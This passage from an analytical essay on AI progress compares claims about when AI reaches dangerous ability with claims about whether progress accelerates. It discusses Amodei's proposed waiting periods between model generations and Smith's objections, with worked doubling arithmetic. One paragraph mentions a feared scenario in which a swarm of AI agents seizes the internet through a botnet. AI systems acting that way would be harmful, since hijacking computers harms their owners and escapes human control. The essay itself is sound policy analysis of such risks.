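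The timing claim doesn't imply accelerating progress either. If a machine surpassed everybody in 2029, Vinge's timing claim would be right, but people would still have to measure whether progress had accelerated before then or did so afterwards.

### Ten years of progress in one

The tenfold speed-up that Ord describes would matter enormously, but it is a very modest change to the curve. If A(t) is the path that AI would follow with only human researchers, the new path is A(10t). If ability used to double once a year, it would now double about every five weeks, and the growth rate would not rise again after that initial jump.

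That single jump could make an early timing claim true. Suppose that in 2030 some milestone is still 50 years away at the human pace of progress. A tenfold speed-up starting that year would bring it forward from 2080 to 2035.

Ord's reasons for worrying about faster AI research also apply to this case. AI development may speed up by more than safety research, deliberation inside companies, or society's ability to understand and respond. Larger jumps between successive models would also give people fewer chances to learn from the problems of intermediate ones. And a laboratory's three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace, which could make the race winner-take-all.

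### Which claim Amodei needs

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used both claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He was concerned about the rate of progress, writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He also had a concern with a date attached. After the Hugging Face break-in, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

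His proposal depends mostly on timing. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make the models safer. This could be true even if progress were not accelerating. If dangerous machines were three years away and adequate safeguards four, slowing the machines' development would help.

The rate claim makes his proposal urgent. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his remark that "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly". Suppose a government starts work on a law when machines are three doublings short of a dangerous level, and the law takes two years. The law arrives a year early if each doubling takes a year, but three months late if the doublings take a year, six months and three months.

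Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is more directly about the rate of progress. It says Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research that improves later models, as quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Michael Parekh's newsletter post *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

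In Ord's terms, a waiting period sets a minimum generation time. If it applied to every developer and covered every kind of improvement, it would rule out singular growth but still allow very fast growth. A year has room for 26 rounds of 14 days, so if ability doubled each round, it would grow 67 million-fold in a year. With 90-day rounds, it would grow only 16-fold.

Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of full recursive self-improvement and AI reaching a critical level. A 14-day wait for each generation would add only 12 weeks in total, while a 90-day wait would add about a year and a half.

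### Smith's objection

Smith's November 2026 essay, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, gives two reasons to doubt that any of this argument about acceleration is useful.

One is that slowing AI can't prevent an explosion. If some level of ability sets it off, AI will reach that level anyway. Halving the pace would only delay the explosion, for example from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. Smith thinks governments could slow AI if they were frightened enough, but he doesn't believe they could stop it completely. Once the explosion began, safety researchers would fall behind immediately.

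Smith also doubts that an explosion would end very differently from today's steady progress. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that human mathematicians had failed to solve, and nobody calls that an intelligence explosion. At the current rate, he expects machines to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

He adds that smooth progress can cause sudden change. Companies tend to adopt a technology once it becomes worth the money, which produces a fast, brief burst of productivity growth. He cites studies of electrification and of computer-controlled machines. If an AI system costs $100 an hour, gets 20% cheaper every year and competes with a worker who earns $30 an hour, it remains more expensive than the worker for five years, and then every employer has a reason to switch at about the same time.

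Smith's second argument is strong and depends only on the timing claim. If steady growth produces superhuman machines within a few decades, the fact that the growth rate has stopped rising is no reason to feel safe. The first argument depends on an extreme version of the rate claim, in which machines become godlike almost immediately after crossing a threshold.

The best reply starts from Smith's own concession that pacing might work if AI progress were steady, but not if it were suddenly super-exponential. Whether the main policy under discussion can succeed therefore depends on the rate of progress, so the rate is worth arguing about. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, similarly says in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that how quickly progress accelerates determines how quickly the risks increase.

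Smith also leaves out the cases between steady growth and an instant explosion. Suppose dangerous machines are ten doublings away, the next doubling takes six months, and safety researchers need six years.

| Later doublings | Time to ten doublings | The same at half speed | Does slowing down give researchers enough time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months each | 5 years | 10 years | Yes |
| Each 10% shorter than the last | 3.3 years | 6.5 years | Yes, barely |
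| Each half as long as the last | 1 year | 2 years | No |

Smith's pessimism fits the third row. In the second row, halving the pace is enough even though growth is super-exponential and heading for an asymptote. Even in the third row, a minimum length for each round would help somewhat. If each doubling takes one round and no round can take less than 90 days, the ten doublings take 2.7 years instead of one. A 14-day minimum adds only two months.

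The most important assumption in this example is the six years, which can't be derived from either claim. Amodei thinks a slowdown of a year or two would help a great deal. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. That is longer than the American lead over China, so he expects it to require an international agreement.
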